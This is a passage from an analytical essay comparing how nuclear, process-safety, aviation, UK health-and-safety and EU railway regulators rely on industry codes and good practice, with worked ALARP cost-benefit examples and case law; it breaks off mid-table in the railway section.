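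Since 1999 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have required its staff to identify every part of a standard that a rule does not adopt and to justify leaving it out. The NRC therefore publishes reasons for its refusals, which makes its rules unusually useful for studying how engineers disagree about warrants.

After welders repair or replace part of a nuclear plant's piping, the plant must usually pressurize it and look for leaks. In the 2023 edition, ASME dropped this test for many welds, including some in the emergency systems that cool the reactor core, if someone had already examined the weld's surface or looked inside it, for example with ultrasound. One of the NRC's proposed conditions would forbid this exemption. The NRC argues that examination techniques are uncertain and that the pressure test provides a second line of defence. The exemption relies on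 the assumption that a repaired weld will hold if an examination finds nothing wrong with it, but the NRC reports that pressure tests in operating plants have found flaws that examinations missed.

ASME and the NRC disagree about whether approvals at individual plants justify a general rule on mechanical clamps, which are fastened around pipes to stop leaks. Earlier editions of the ASME code prohibited these clamps on several kinds of piping, including pipes more than six inches across and pipes that form part of the containment boundary, the barrier that keeps radioactive material inside. ASME removed the prohibitions, partly because the NRC had approved exceptions at individual plants. The NRC replied that its approval for a large pipe had concerned a discharge line whose clamp did not affect the system's ability to remove heat. General permission would let plants clamp many joints in one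 system, which together might weaken it. The agency proposes to restore the prohibitions. As Hitchcock's point about possible warrants would suggest, the argument for allowing one clamp was not enough to support a general rule.

The NRC sometimes drops a condition it has imposed on a standard. In the late 1990s ASME changed how often junior inspectors must renew their certificates, from every three years to every five. The NRC had little confidence in inspectors' qualifications at the time, and in 2002 it imposed a condition that kept the interval at three years. In August 2024 ASME asked the agency to remove the condition. It argued that inspectors now do eight hours of mandatory hands-on practice, and that other industries and countries that use the five-year interval have seen no loss of skill. The NRC agreed and proposed to drop the condition. ASME was asking for the same interval the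 NRC had rejected more than twenty years earlier, but it now had a strong enough case to persuade the agency.

### How the NRC sorts code cases

The NRC separately reviews the code cases that ASME issues between editions, and puts each one it reviews on one of several published lists. It approves some as they stand and attaches conditions to others that it finds generally sound but incomplete. It lists the rest in a guide titled *ASME Code Cases Not Approved for Use*. A plant cannot use one of these on ASME's approval alone, but it can ask the NRC for permission to use it in its own circumstances.

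Using an approved code case is optional, but a plant that chooses one must follow all of it or ask permission to deviate. If experience shows that the method in an approved case is inadequate and ASME revises or withdraws the case, the NRC amends its list.

Until recently, even an uncontroversial code case had to wait for a full rulemaking, with a proposal, a comment period and a final rule. In July 2024, the NRC (2024) announced a faster procedure for cases that needed no conditions and were unlikely to attract serious objections. *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (NRC, 2025) used this procedure. It was a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless someone objects with a good enough reason. The NRC published it on 26 September 2025 and gave the public until 25 November to send a "significant adverse comment".

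A comment counts as significant and adverse if it opposes the rule for a reason serious enough to need a substantive answer, shows that the rule would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change, or causes the staff to make a change that is more than editorial. The NRC received four comments, two of them anonymous. It reported in *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2026) that none met the criteria and confirmed that the rule had taken effect on 26 January 2026. The criteria give the NRC a good deal of discretion over whether an objection stops a rule, since one sign that a comment is significant is that it has led the staff to reconsider.

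Harder cases still go through the slower process. The proposed rule of February 2026 covered the new edition of the code and eleven code cases. The NRC would approve two of these as written, both about testing pumps, and the other nine with conditions.

One of the nine, N-806-2, covers buried pipes thinned by corrosion, which can buckle under the pressure of the surrounding soil. ASME's rule limits the outside pressure to half the pressure at which the pipe would buckle. The NRC compared this with three independent published references that use a similar equation but divide the buckling pressure by 2.5 where the depth of soil is twice the pipe's diameter, and by 3 where the soil is shallower. It required these larger margins on the basis of the references, without running new tests. A pipe that would buckle at 600 kilopascals could therefore carry 300 under ASME's rule, but only 240 or 200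 under the NRC's condition, depending on the depth of soil.

The NRC refused a change in another code case, N-716-4, for lack of backing. When inspectors find a serious crack in a weld, they have to examine other welds that may have the same problem. Suppose metal fatigue cracks a weld that was also exposed to corrosion. The previous version of the code case extended the search to other welds exposed to fatigue. The new version would let a plant examine only welds exposed to both fatigue and corrosion. The NRC said ASME had provided "an insufficient technical basis" for believing that this narrower search would reveal how far the problem extended. It did not assert that the search would miss cracks.

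Comments on the proposal closed on 28 April 2026. The final rule is scheduled for 20 January 2027, according to the 1 September update of *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, compiles from the NRC's published plans. As of early December 2026, the conditions described here are still proposals.

Plants can already ask to depart from most of 10 CFR 50.55a. A plant must show either that its alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality or safety. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal that covers much more than this section, would keep both tests but let plants request alternatives to every requirement in the section. In May 2025, the president had ordered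 the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposal strips out "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The final version is due in February 2027. If the NRC adopts the change, plants will be able to argue for more departures case by case without seeking a formal exemption.

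### Process plants: the employer chooses

OSHA's process safety management standard covers plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but contains no formula for the thickness of a tank. Participants in the rulemaking suggested the phrase to OSHA. Employers must also follow these practices when they inspect and test equipment, which they must do as often as the manufacturer and good practice recommend, and more often if experience shows a need.

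OSHA's standard does not define the phrase. Inspectors rely on an enforcement memorandum by Galassi (2016), in *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, written when Thomas Galassi directed the agency's enforcement programs. It describes four kinds of source:

- codes that governments have widely adopted, such as the National Electrical Code;
- consensus documents from organizations that follow ANSI's procedure or a similar one, such as ASME's code for process piping;
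- documents that an industry produces without that procedure, such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets on handling chlorine;
- an employer's internal standards.

Manufacturers' recommendations can also count. The memorandum does not rank the sources, and the employer chooses among them. For example, the American Petroleum Institute and the International Organization for Standardization publish similar but not identical rules for installing relief valves, and OSHA accepts either.

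The practice an employer chooses has to suit the equipment, so OSHA may cite an employer who uses an inspection routine from ammonia refrigeration in a refinery. If the chosen standard leaves some hazards uncontrolled, the employer has to find or write something that covers them.

Employers may write internal standards to turn a published standard into detailed procedures for their own site, cover unusual equipment that no published standard addresses, fill a gap in a published standard, control a hazard better than the published standard does, or replace one that is out of date. The internal standard must still be recognized and generally accepted good practice, so an employer cannot make a poor practice acceptable by writing it down. An employer that ignores internal standards stricter than the published ones may face a citation under other parts of the process safety standard, even though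 its equipment meets the published standards.

Much equipment in chemical plants is older than the current standards. If no suitable standard existed when a tank was built, or if the trade no longer uses the one its builders followed, the employer must determine and document that the tank is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating safely. When a committee tightens a standard, employers do not have to upgrade existing equipment unless the new text is explicitly retroactive, but they must still show that the equipment is safe. Similarly, the edition of the code that governs a nuclear plant's construction depends on the date of its construction permit and does not change afterwards unless the owner wants it to.

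Galassi also warns against combining individual provisions from several standards that address similar hazards. Committees write the requirements in a standard to work together, so a mixture may leave a hazard uncontrolled. For example, a company that took its wall thickness from Division 2 of the ASME vessel code and its analysis from the less demanding Division 1 would have a thin-walled vessel that nobody had checked for fatigue. A mixture can also be better than any single standard, so OSHA judges mixtures case by case.

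### "Shall", "should" and the change of 2016

Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Once an employer has adopted a standard, OSHA has to decide how much weight each word carries. It gave one answer in a June 2015 memorandum, *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2015), and a noticeably different one eleven months later.

| Employer's conduct | OSHA's response in 2015 | OSHA's response in 2016 |
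|---|---|---|
| Departs from a "shall" or "shall not" | Presumes a violation | Presumes a violation, but lets the employer explain why its approach is still good practice |
| Follows a "should" | Presumes that this is acceptable | Presumes that this is acceptable |
| Does not follow a "should" | Checks whether the employer has shown that its alternative is at least as protective, or that the provision does not apply | Presumes no violation, and checks whether the approach is good practice |
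| Does what the standard says it "should not" do | Presumes a violation | Presumes no violation, and checks whether the approach is good practice |
| Uses an internal standard where a published one exists | Requires at least as much protection as the published standard gives | Requires good practice, without mentioning that comparison |

The only reason the 2016 memorandum gives for replacing its predecessor is clarification, and Galassi says it "does not reflect any substantive change in OSHA enforcement policy". That is hard to reconcile with the fourth row of the table, which shows that the 2016 memorandum dropped a presumption of guilt. The memorandum also adds that employers need not document departures from "should" and "should not" provisions, as long as they document that their equipment complies with good practice overall.

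The reason may be partly legal. Both memoranda carry a notice that OSHA's interpretations cannot create new obligations for employers, and the 2015 version came close to doing so when it treated a committee's advice as binding. There is also a good engineering argument for the later version. Committees often choose "should" because they know that a practice will not suit every plant, and an inspector who reads the word as "shall" gives the recommendation more force than the committee intended. But the change moved work from employers to inspectors, who can no longer start by comparing an unusual approach with the published standard and must judge whether it is good enough.

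### Who has to persuade whom

An aircraft manufacturer that uses an accepted standard has to show only that its design meets it. To get an airplane certified under a different standard, the manufacturer must also persuade the FAA that the substitute serves the purpose of the rule. Putting the burden of argument on whoever departs from common practice is reasonable where that practice has a good record, but it also makes it harder for a better method to replace an old one.

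Nuclear plants face the same burden when they ask for an alternative. The NRC must also justify each part of the ASME code that it declines to adopt. If its staff are uneasy about a new provision but cannot say what is wrong with it, the provision will probably become law. N-716-4 suggests that the NRC's burden is not very heavy, though, since the agency can also refuse a change on the ground that ASME has not justified it.

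A chemical company can start a process without anyone approving its choice of standard. It must document that its equipment complies, but OSHA has to send an inspector, find a fault and issue a citation, then prove the violation if the company contests it. The presumption attached to "shall" makes OSHA's task much easier, because an inspector can point to a mandatory clause in a standard the company itself selected. In a dispute about a "should", the inspector needs an engineering argument.

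### Speed

OSHA's model admits new practices fastest, because a company can adopt one as soon as it has reason to think the practice is recognized and generally accepted. The FAA accepted the 2024 edition of the ASTM package in May 2025.

The NRC is much slower. ASME publishes a new edition every two years, but the NRC took more than three to adopt the 2021 edition, which it did on 30 August 2024 in its *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024). If it adopts the 2023 edition in January 2027, that will also have taken more than three years. The direct final rule shortened the last stage to four months for simple code cases, but some of these came from supplements to the 2021 edition and had already waited a long time.

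Some of this delay is useful, since it gives engineers elsewhere time to discover mistakes in a new provision before it becomes compulsory. But it holds up good provisions as much as bad ones. Even small errors in the regulation are hard to correct, because the NRC has to amend a federal regulation to remove them. The February 2026 proposal would correct several wrong paragraph numbers and a heading that refers to "Section XV" of the code instead of Section XI.

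### How each model can fail

The FAA's approach works badly if an applicant or a local office applies an accepted standard to an airplane it was not written for. The agency tries to prevent this by excluding novel designs, but designs change gradually, and someone has to decide when an unusual wing makes a conventional airplane novel. With case-by-case approval, different offices may also accept different things. Issue papers receive higher-level review partly to keep decisions consistent, but outsiders cannot easily check whether this works when the alternatives are private.

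When the NRC makes a mistake in a rule, every plant may have to follow it until the agency amends the rule. Approval can also fail when people misread what it covers. Code case N-752 lets plants apply lighter requirements to repairs on less important piping. A footnote about which quality-assurance duties still applied confused several plants, so in 2025 the NRC issued a notice explaining that the duties in its own regulations remained in force.

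Under OSHA's model, a company can use an unsuitable standard for years without anyone in government knowing, and the first outsider to examine the choice may be an accident investigator. Galassi reports that inspectors have also made the error the memorandum warns employers about, sometimes citing ammonia refrigeration plants under petroleum-industry relief-valve rules that did not apply to them. Inspectors need a lot of specialized knowledge to avoid this error, because they may visit a refinery one month and a cold store the next.

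All three regulators depend on the industries they oversee for much of that knowledge. NRC engineers vote on code cases in ASME's committees, and the NRC wrote in a January 2026 notice that the committee process "addresses the same issues that would be considered in an NRC safety evaluation". The agency then makes its own decision. Taking part lets its engineers see the reasoning behind a proposal and influence the proposal early. They made more than 40 comments on one code case, about how cracks grow in the steel of reactor components, while ASME was still drafting it. But engineers who have spent years negotiating a text may find it harder to reject afterwards. To guard against this, colleagues and managers who were not on the committee review the text.

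Plants use N-752 to sort piping by importance, with the help of a computer model that estimates the likelihood of various accidents. In the latest version, ASME removed a requirement to keep the model up to date. The NRC proposes to put back a review at least once every two refueling outages, because changes to the plant could make the sorting wrong. The agency relies on peer reviewers for the quality of the model itself, however, and it accepts procedures written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, for confirming that a plant has dealt with the reviewers' findings. The NRC says it aims to remove the need for its own staff to review each plant's model.

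OSHA's dependence is greater because "generally accepted" refers to what the industry accepts. If every refinery adopted the same lax inspection interval, an inspector would struggle to show that it was not generally accepted and would have to argue instead that it was not good engineering. This is close to the relativism that worried Toulmin's critics. However, Galassi tells inspectors to notify the national office if a published standard seems to have become less protective, and says the agency has sometimes concluded that provisions in published documents were no longer good practice.

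To use that power, a regulator needs evidence from outside the committee. The NRC could oppose ASME on pressure tests because it knew of leaks that examinations had missed. An OSHA inspector, by contrast, usually starts with the documents the employer has chosen to keep.

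## How UK law gives weight to relevant good practice

British regulators also rely on what an industry accepts as good practice, but they apply it under a broader legal duty than OSHA's RAGAGEP rule. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers, and anyone else its work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually speak of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and regulators treat the two phrases as equivalent. The Act sets only this goal, so the employer has to work out how to meet it, and an inspector decides whether the answer is good enough. The inspector comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in most high-hazard industries and from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on nuclear sites.

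### The coal mine case

The courts' reading of "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act. A miner named Edwards was killed when the side of an underground colliery road collapsed at a point with no timber supports. The National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised mines, argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every pit. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some roads were much more likely to collapse than others, and the Board had not compared the risk with the cost for the road where Edwards died.

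HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, quotes the court's comparison. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave the risk alone only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

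Employers are therefore expected to adopt a safety measure unless they can show why they should not, so costs and benefits are not weighed equally. The standard is the same whatever the employer's finances.

### The calculation, with numbers

Suppose a chemical store has a one in 10,000 chance each year of a release that would kill ten people living next door. A better shut-off system would cut the chance to one in 100,000 for the 25 years the store has left. On average the system would prevent

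(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 × 25 = 0.0225 deaths.

British officials put a monetary value on this benefit using the value of a prevented fatality, which the Department for Transport derives from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The figure has recently been a little over £2 million. Using £2 million for simplicity, the benefit is worth £45,000. If the system costs £300,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

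An ALARP analysis multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed the factor. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (last revised in October 2025), repeats a suggestion that John Locke, a former head of HSE, made at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and about ten for higher risks to the public.

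Each neighbour of the store has a one in 10,000 chance of being killed in a given year, which HSE regards as the most a member of the public should have to tolerate. A factor of ten is therefore reasonable. It raises the limit on spending to £450,000, so the operator must buy the system. With a factor of two, the limit would be £90,000, and the operator could refuse.

Once the system is in place, another device that cut the remaining risk tenfold would prevent only a tenth as many deaths. Its benefit would be £4,500, or £45,000 with the factor of ten, so the operator could reject it if it cost much more than £45,000.

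This simple version leaves out the cost of cleaning up after an accident, which ONR would usually add to the benefit, and doesn't adjust for spending money now to save lives later. The one in 10,000 is the least reliable number, because an estimate of how often a rare accident happens can easily be wrong by more than the disproportion factor. ONR tells inspectors not to accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument, and says most ALARP arguments don't need one.

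The factor also has a moral purpose. The neighbours bear the risk while the operator would save the £300,000. If cost and safety benefit were weighed equally, the operator could leave the neighbours' lives at risk to save itself money whenever a precaution cost even slightly more than its benefit was worth.

### Good practice instead of arithmetic

A factory owner who fits a guard to a metal press follows the published standard for press guards rather than estimating how many injuries the guard will prevent. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) allows inspectors to accept relevant good practice in place of all or part of a calculation weighing risk against cost. The people who drew up the standard and the regulator who recognised it have already weighed the two for a typical press, so an owner with a typical press need not do it again.

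This amounts to a warrant in Toulmin's sense: if an employer applies this practice in these circumstances, one may conclude that the risk is ALARP. The warrant is partly empirical, because the guard has to keep hands out of the press, and partly evaluative, because someone has judged that an even better guard would cost too much for the extra safety it provided.

HSE recognises a practice only if it meets several conditions:

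- it takes account of the risk to individuals and to society, public concern, the costs and benefits, and how feasible and effective the controls are;
- it relies as far as possible on removing hazards, avoiding risks, and controlling them at source with engineering;
- it relies as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment, such as telling workers to wear ear defenders;
- it clearly defines its scope and the circumstances in which it is relevant;
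- it is written down, or is a well-defined and established custom in the industry.

The scope condition addresses the problem Hitchcock raised, that the same evidence can fit a narrow rule or a wide one. Someone has to state which presses the guard suits before other owners can rely on it. None of the conditions requires a record of fewer accidents among firms that follow the practice. HSE must consider how well the controls work, but it can use engineering judgment to do so.

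HSE says it decides what counts as good practice by consensus, after talking to employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers and safety professionals. It distinguishes good practice from best practice, which usually goes beyond the legal minimum. If a few firms voluntarily adopt stricter controls, inspectors may not demand the same of other firms until HSE has evaluated those controls and recognised them as good practice.

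Unlike OSHA, ONR ranks its sources of good practice, by the weight a court would probably give them:

1. approved codes of practice;
2. guidance that regulators publish, including ONR's own guides for inspectors;
3. other written sources, such as national and international standards and documents from industry bodies and professional institutes;
4. unwritten but well-established practice in an industry.

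A British Standard for pressure vessels, written by a committee much like ASME's, would therefore come third. The ranking is based on legal authority, and a good international standard may well draw on more engineering work than a regulator's guide.

### What an approved code does in court

HSE can approve a code of practice after consultation and with the consent of a government minister. If prosecutors prove in a criminal trial that an employer did not follow the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law some other way. An employer who follows the code does enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers.

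If a code tells employers to test gas alarms every month and an employer tests them every three months, prosecutors need only prove the three-month interval. The employer then has to persuade the court that its arrangement satisfied the law, perhaps because its alarms test themselves daily and report any fault. Without the code, the two sides might spend most of the trial arguing about how often gas alarms need testing.

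For duties that contain the words "reasonably practicable", section 40 of the 1974 Act already requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so the code mainly gives the defendant a definite standard to match. The code shifts the burden of proof more noticeably for duties without those words, such as the duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, because prosecutors would otherwise have to prove the shortcoming.

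Other kinds of good practice have no such effect. ONR calls relevant good practice a regulatory policy concept that "has no legal basis and is not referenced in legislation". ONR's opinion about what counts as good practice would probably persuade a court, but an operator may choose how to reduce the risk to ALARP.

In practice, the operator has less freedom than this suggests, because neither HSE nor ONR normally accepts less protection than current good practice would give. Both may ask an operator who departs from good practice to show that the alternative is at least as safe. That is stricter than the *Edwards* test, under which an operator could in principle show that good practice itself was grossly disproportionate on an unusual site.

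Operators must compare an existing plant with modern good practice, but they need only make the improvements that are reasonably practicable, which may mean a partial upgrade. ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to improve a plant if the closing date is irrevocable and usually no more than ten years away.

### When little practice exists

ONR says the concept of good practice "is less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances". In such cases, the operator starts by applying whatever existing practice fits, then asks what else would reduce the risk, and adopts every further measure that is not grossly disproportionate. ONR expects the operator to write down all the options it considered, beginning with the safest, and to justify the one it chose. Where an accident could kill many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable.

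The developer of a new technology therefore has to do the weighing that committees and regulators have already done for established ones. It also has poorer data to work with, because nobody has run the technology long enough to know how often it fails.

When a company copies an existing reactor, ONR allows the plant as built to serve as the template, generally without reopening ALARP arguments the operator has already justified, provided the overall risk is low and the copy follows within a reasonable time. The operator still has to take account of differences between the sites and anything it learned from building and running the first plant.

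### How long can an employer rely on a code?

Good practice can go out of date while firms still follow it. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court had to decide when employers should have noticed that this had happened.

Stephanie Baker lost some of her hearing after working for many years in a knitting factory in the English East Midlands, where the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels. In 1972 the government had issued a code of practice that set a limit of 90 decibels averaged over an eight-hour day. Noise at 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of noise at 85. The code stated that its limit would not protect everyone and that employers should go lower where reasonably practicable. During the 1970s researchers published data that a specialist could use to estimate how many workers would lose hearing below 90 decibels. A 1986 European directive led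 to British regulations that, from January 1990, required employers to take action once noise reached 85 decibels.

The trial judge held that an average employer could rely on the code until those regulations came into force. Two large companies in the same litigation, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood the risk by early 1983, and the judge gave them until January 1985 to protect their workers. The Court of Appeal set earlier dates and found for Baker. The Supreme Court restored the judge's decision by three votes to two, so Baker lost.

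The judges applied a test from *Stokes v GKN* (1968). Under that test, a reasonable employer may follow a recognised general practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad, but must keep reasonably up to date as knowledge develops. An employer that knows more than others may have to do more than they do. Lord Dyson, in the majority, added that following an official code will often, but not always, be a defence, because the code might, for instance, have been weakened by lobbying or have fallen behind the science.

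The 90-decibel rule remained accepted long after evidence against it began to accumulate, and some of the people it was supposed to protect went partly deaf. The court held that an ordinary employer could not be blamed for trusting the rule, without holding that the rule had been safe. The ruling is fair to a small knitwear firm, which could hardly second-guess the government on acoustics, but it leaves the injured worker without compensation. It also exposes companies with good safety departments to liability sooner than companies without them. In this case, being better informed brought the date of liability forward by five years, although the duty to keep up with new knowledge limits any advantage in staying ignorant.

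In that case, Lord Mance called the *Edwards* test of "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which requires only that the employer did what was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts, and ONR's guide still uses the *Edwards* test.

### The complaint from the nuclear industry

The remark became politically important in November 2025. The government had asked the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a taskforce on why nuclear projects in Britain are so slow and expensive. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) made 47 recommendations and blamed part of the problem on how the industry and its regulators apply ALARP.

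Fingleton argues that good practice has turned into a set of requirements. ONR writes guidance to help its inspectors judge safety cases. Designers read it as a list of what ONR wants and comply with all of it, because arguing would take longer and might annoy the regulator. Some people in the industry mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice". The newest plant then becomes evidence of good practice, and the next designer must start from there, so standards rise with each plant even if nobody has found a new danger.

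Radiation doses are the clearest example. HSE regards a one in a million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable, and radiation scientists assume that each sievert of dose adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year, which ONR uses as its "basic safety objective" for people outside a nuclear site. The legal limit for exposing the public is 1 millisievert a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

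ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then a division of HSE, lowered dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. Fingleton quotes ONR's later statement that the reductions "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates". That is good evidence of a ratchet, since the regulator expected lower doses because the industry had already reduced them. The comparison with natural radiation is less persuasive, because people cannot avoid most background radiation and its existence does not entitle a company to add to it. But 0.02 millisieverts is a very small dose, and a designer who treats it as a target may spend a great deal to reach it.

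Fingleton also describes ONR's assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which keeps used fuel in a pool on the operating deck. Some inspectors objected to this layout, citing a rule at Sizewell B that limits lifts to 30 centimetres. The rule was good practice, but it was not relevant because Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after much time and expense. Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters to the reactor, which reduced the dose by only a ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

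Operators sometimes do this to themselves. One told the taskforce that it had avoided modular construction partly because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less elaborate earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

These stories make the mechanism believable, but they do not show how common it is. The taskforce does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, and outsiders cannot check whether the cases are typical. The cases also do not show how much ALARP contributes to Britain's high nuclear costs. Fingleton also blames overlapping regulators, planning law, indecisive ministers and an industry with little financial reason to economise.

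### A different test

Fingleton would replace gross disproportion with a test of whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. New regulations would list what to consider:

- the nature of the hazard;
- how likely it is to occur;
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people;
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
- relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator;
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, or restrict it.

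The last item resembles a provision in the Compensation Act 2006 that lets courts consider, in negligence cases, whether a precaution would stop people from doing something worthwhile. In nuclear power, the item would let an operator count the benefits of the electricity. Fingleton calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by replacing gas. ONR currently believes it has no lawful authority to weigh the need for decarbonisation in its decisions.

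Under the new test, the operator of the chemical store could probably refuse the £300,000 shut-off system, whose benefit is £45,000, although the number of people at risk might still mean the operator has to install it. The result would be harder to predict than with a disproportion factor, because the items on the list have no stated weights. Fingleton wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more often, which would make the missing weights matter more.

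He also proposed that ministers direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to. At present the duty applies however small the risk, although ONR chooses not to pursue the smallest ones.

On the day the taskforce reported, the lawyer Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that the consequences could reach well beyond reactors. The 1974 Act also covers factories, building sites and hospitals, and a new meaning for "reasonably practicable" could apply to all of them.

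### The replies

HSE had rejected the idea of a ratchet long before the taskforce existed. In its guide to ALARP, HSE calls it a fallacy that the duty means continually raising standards, and tells staff to accept weaker controls if new evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. Defenders of ONR's numerical safety objectives likewise told the taskforce that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop. Fingleton answered that people naturally aim for something called an objective, and that ONR also says the objectives reflect modern standards.

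The two sides partly agree. The written policy is more flexible than the critics suggest, although it has led people to behave more rigidly than was intended. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes an industry that pursues zero risk and pushes ALARP to its limit because people perceive the consequences of a nuclear failure as very severe.

ONR has mostly treated the problem as one of misunderstanding. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* reports that ONR set up a Regulatory Policy Team to review key documents and run workshops for its inspectors and industry on concepts such as relevant good practice. This work supports a statement of shared principles, the UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry*. The statement still says that operators mostly show ALARP by applying established good practice and standards. It also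 warns that cautious assumptions accumulate when engineers analyse very unlikely events. If an engineer doubles the estimated harm at each of four steps as a precaution, the final figure is sixteen times too high.

Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets tolerable risk, and new regulations on proportionality after a summer consultation. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, or HSE's general framework for other industries. The proposal to treat very small risks as automatically ALARP went to the panel.

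The document does not make clear whether ministers mean to keep gross disproportion. In one passage they promise to define the term in legislation, and in another they promise to define proportionality along the lines Fingleton suggested. The document also gets the current test backwards, saying that employers must take a measure provided that the *benefit* is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, which would excuse them from the most worthwhile measures. Three days later, a minister promised to clarify how proportionality applies "in nuclear" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026), which suggests a narrower change than the one Nail foresaw.

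The work is behind schedule. The panel was supposed to report by June. On 30 September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The think tank also said the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that in late November the government still planned to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027.

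### What ONR has changed

ONR can rewrite its own guidance without waiting for Parliament. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR told the Chancellor in September 2026 that it had published revised advice on writing clearer and more proportionate safety cases. At the end of that month, ONR issued a policy on how inspectors should use relevant good practice. The policy repeats that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and it lets inspectors draw on industries other than nuclear.

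The larger change is to the Safety Assessment Principles, the main document that inspectors use to judge nuclear safety cases. ONR consulted on a new edition from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR's October 2025 guide to ALARP still described the principles as representing relevant good practice. ONR's draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), describes most of them as only "a source of potential good practice", and the inspector has to decide which are relevant to a given plant.

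ONR has also renamed the basic safety objective the "regulatory focus level", and the draft states that these levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". Inspectors should not seek further improvements once the risk is below these levels, provided the risk estimate is credible. For an individual's risk of dying in a nuclear accident, the level is one in a million a year, the figure HSE has long used for a broadly acceptable risk. The new name addresses Fingleton's complaint about how people read the old one, but designers who want a quick approval will still know that inspectors stop seeking improvements at one in a million.

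Operators may use their own measures of risk and propose approaches that differ from the principles. Inspectors must consider such proposals on their merits, but still need assurance that the result is as safe as if the operator had followed the principles. This gives an operator with a new kind of reactor more choice about how to argue for its safety, without much reducing what it has to prove.

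## How railways choose among three grounds for accepting a risk

A railway company in the European Union that makes a major change must choose among three ways to show that the risk is acceptable, whereas a British nuclear operator may propose its own way of arguing that a plant is safe. The railway company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare its system with one already in safe use, or estimate the risk and show that it is low enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out these options in a "common safety method" for changes to the railway. The European Commission wanted a common method partly because countries had different ways of deciding whether a train or a signalling system was safe, which it saw as an obstacle to opening up the railway market.

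The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant. If it is, the proposer defines the system, identifies its hazards, justifies accepting each risk on one or more of the three grounds, and shows that the finished system meets the resulting safety requirements. An independent assessment body checks how the proposer did all this.

### Is the change significant?

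Suppose a railway wants to replace the relays at a level crossing with a programmable controller that will detect approaching trains, start the warning lights and lower the barriers. The railway could skip the whole process if the change could not affect safety, but this one obviously could. Unless national rules determine whether the change is significant, the railway must judge that by six criteria.

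| Criterion | At the level crossing |
|---|---|
| Consequence of failure, in a credible worst case | A train hits a car |
| Novelty, for the industry or for the company | Other railways use such controllers, but this one never has |
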